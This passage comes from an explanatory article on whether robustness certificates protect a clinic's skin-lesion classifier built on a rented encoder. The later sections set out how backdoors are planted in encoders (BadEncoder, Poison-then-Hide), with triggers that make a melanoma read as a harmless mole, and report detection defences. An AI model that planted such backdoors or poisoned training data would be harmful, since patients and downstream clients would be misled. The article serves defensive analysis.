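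Against a smoothed classifier, the attack uses the share of votes for each label, the gradients of those shares and at least a rough estimate of the noise level σ. Against bound propagation, it uses the model's gradients, predictions and certificates. Someone who sees only a label and a radius on the clinic's website couldn't run the attack as tested, but could combine the published radii with gradients from a stolen copy of the model.

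If the clinic publishes the vote, anyone can work out the radius, even if the clinic hides it. For example, if 90% of noisy copies get the label "refer" and σ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.64. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the label. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, also lists this use of certificates as a risk.

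A clinic that wants to show users how robust its classifier is could publish the classifier's certified accuracy on a test set. That figure doesn't reveal how close any particular photograph is to the decision boundary. Staff who already have trusted access to the model can still see the certified radius for each photograph.

### Do certificates provide security?

Four of the five researchers behind that attack argue more broadly, in the position paper mentioned at the start (Cullen et al., 2025), that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may do harm if people misunderstand it.

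A certificate contains no information about whether an input is genuine or its label is correct. For example, a classifier could return the same label for every input, always with 75% of the votes. At σ = 0.5, every input would get a radius of 0.34, however many of the labels were wrong.

They also point out that attackers don't have to keep the Euclidean length of a change small. Suppose that neighbouring values in a 32-by-32 photograph typically differ by 10 levels. Moving the whole picture one pixel sideways is then a change of length 2.2, which a person would hardly notice. That length is about 12 times the best average radius in the two-query experiments on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. Even a large radius means little to users who don't know how far apart genuine images in their data are.

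The most practical worry Cullen and colleagues raise in their position paper is about the word "guarantee". A hospital manager who hears that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, and the certificate then becomes what they call "security theater". They think this is likely, but they don't measure how users react. They consider only a missing certificate reliable enough to act on. For the clinic, that could mean sending every photograph without a certificate to a dermatologist.

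#### The case for certificates

The best reply relies on certified accuracy, which Qu and colleagues describe as the lowest accuracy that any attack of a given size can cause on the test set. Suppose the clinic's certified accuracy is 70% at a radius of 0.1. Then no attack smaller than 0.1, even one nobody has invented yet, can make the classifier wrong on more than 30% of the test photographs.

Empirical defences offer no such lower bound, because a stronger attack can reduce their measured accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, draws the same contrast and adds that certificates are often conservative.

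Certified accuracy counts wrong labels as failures, so a classifier that always returns the same label scores 50% on a balanced test set with two labels, no better than guessing.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) supports the claim that certificates withstand testing. It planted special examples, called canaries, in the training data of models certified by smoothing and by CROWN-IBP, and none of its targeted attacks on the canaries succeeded within a positive certified radius. But with smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary examples, while overall robust accuracy changed only modestly. A model can therefore have a good average and still give some inputs almost no protection, so the clinic has reason to check individual radii as well.

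The reply is right about the test set, because the clinic knows those photographs are genuine and has their correct labels. When a new photograph arrives, the clinic doesn't know whether it is genuine or what its correct label is, so the position paper is right about that case. The bound applies to new patients only if their photographs resemble the test set and attackers keep their changes below the stated size.

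Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect misleading presentation to undo the benefit. Their concern is a good reason to describe certificates precisely, but not to abandon them. The clinic could tell its staff that no change shorter than 0.1 would alter this label, and that they still need to check where the photograph came from and whether the diagnosis makes sense.

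### An encoder with a backdoor

So far, the attacker has altered photographs. Someone who can alter the encoder can mount a more powerful attack by planting a *backdoor*. The encoder then works normally on ordinary photographs but returns misleading features for any that contain a particular pattern, called the *trigger*.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to plant a backdoor in an encoder without touching the client's data or training. The attacker picks a target label and finds a picture that belongs to it, such as a harmless mole. The attacker then retrains the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same feature vector as the mole, while images without the trigger keep their old vectors. A clinic that trains its classifier on untampered photographs will correctly learn to label the mole's vector "leave". The classifier will then give the same label to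 a melanoma with the trigger.

An attacker can target many clients through one encoder. Jia and colleagues put triggers for three different tasks into a single encoder. The triggers worked on 93% of traffic sign images and on all images in the other two tasks. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.4 points, so clients would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The attack also succeeded more than 99% of the time on CLIP.

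Jia and colleagues name an untrusted service provider as a possible attacker. Jia and Gong later designed the two-query service with Qu, but its threat model covers only altered test inputs, not a malicious provider.

The provider may not know about the backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that attackers can release a compromised encoder or plant poisoned images on the web for others to train on. Clients that use the same encoder also share its ordinary weaknesses. Lei and colleagues consider attackers who use the encoder alone to craft adversarial examples meant to fool every classifier built on it, whatever its task.

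#### Backdoors that survive further training

Clients who hold an encoder's weights can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning. One older attack's success rate fell from 99% to zero when the victim retrained every layer. The clinic can't do this because its rented encoder stays frozen.

Fine-tuning is no longer a dependable remedy for backdoors. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They chose a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models, trained the encoder on the trigger and the expected task together, and suppressed the trigger's effect before release. A provider that downloads such an encoder, fine-tunes it and rents it out could activate the backdoor without knowing it.

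One test used microscope images of lymph nodes, with "no tumor" as the target label. The victims fine-tuned the encoder on images from three hospitals, and Jin and colleagues tested it on images from a fourth. With a standard 50-layer network, the trigger changed the label from "tumor" to "no tumor" on 72% of tumor images. With DINOv2, it did so on 40%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 99%.

The attacker has to anticipate the client's task. A backdoor prepared for house numbers almost never worked after the client fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits. Six of the seven defences tested either failed to stop the attack or were too damaging to use against it. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%, but it works only on CLIP.

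### Do any certificates cover backdoors?

Ordinary certificates, such as those from CROWN and randomized smoothing, hold no matter who trained the encoder, so a backdoor trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change a photograph's label.

Most published triggers change an image by much more than the certified radius. The average radius in the two-query experiments on 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images was at most 0.174. BadEncoder used a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on images of the same size. Placing that square over mid-grey pixels is a change of length 8.7. For a square of 3 by 3 pixels, which was enough for one of the tasks, the length is 2.6.

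The encoder maps a photograph containing the trigger close to a typical harmless mole, which may lie far from the clinic's decision boundary and so have a large R_F. If the encoder is also stable around the altered photograph, the clinic gets a large, correct radius for a wrong label, and the certificate may look reassuring.

Other certificates don't fill the gap:

- **Certificates against patches.** PatchGuard certifies that no patch up to a given size can change a label. Jia and colleagues found that it reduced BadEncoder's success to between 46% and 60%, but its certified accuracy was zero on all three tasks. They suspect that the bound is loose because it allows a different patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same one.
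- **Certificates against poisoned examples.** LeFCert limits the effect of altered examples in the client's own training set. It doesn't cover an altered encoder.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** PANDA could prove that a bound holds for the encoder the provider committed to. If that encoder has a backdoor, the proof is still valid.
- **Certificates for language models.** *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops a certified defence against backdoors in pre-trained text models. Nobody appears to have adapted it to a rented image encoder.

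No published certificate for this setting therefore covers a backdoor with a trigger of realistic size.

The clinic can look for signs of a backdoor without the encoder's weights. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of large, independently trained encoders to agree on which images are similar. The clinic would run one or more trusted public encoders, such as DINOv2, on its own machine. It would then train a small network to recognize whether the service's feature vector and the public encoders' vectors come from the same image. Training requires clean photographs but no labels. A trigger that makes the rented encoder represent a melanoma as a harmless mole should leave the public encoders' vectors mostly unchanged, and the network would flag the mismatch.

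Chen and colleagues tested the method on more than ten attacks, but it doesn't provide a certificate against backdoors. They prove a limit on its error rate only for vectors from unrelated images, not for vectors that an attacker has designed to pass the check. The public encoders must also give clearly different vectors to melanomas and harmless moles. If they don't, a switch from one to the other will look normal.
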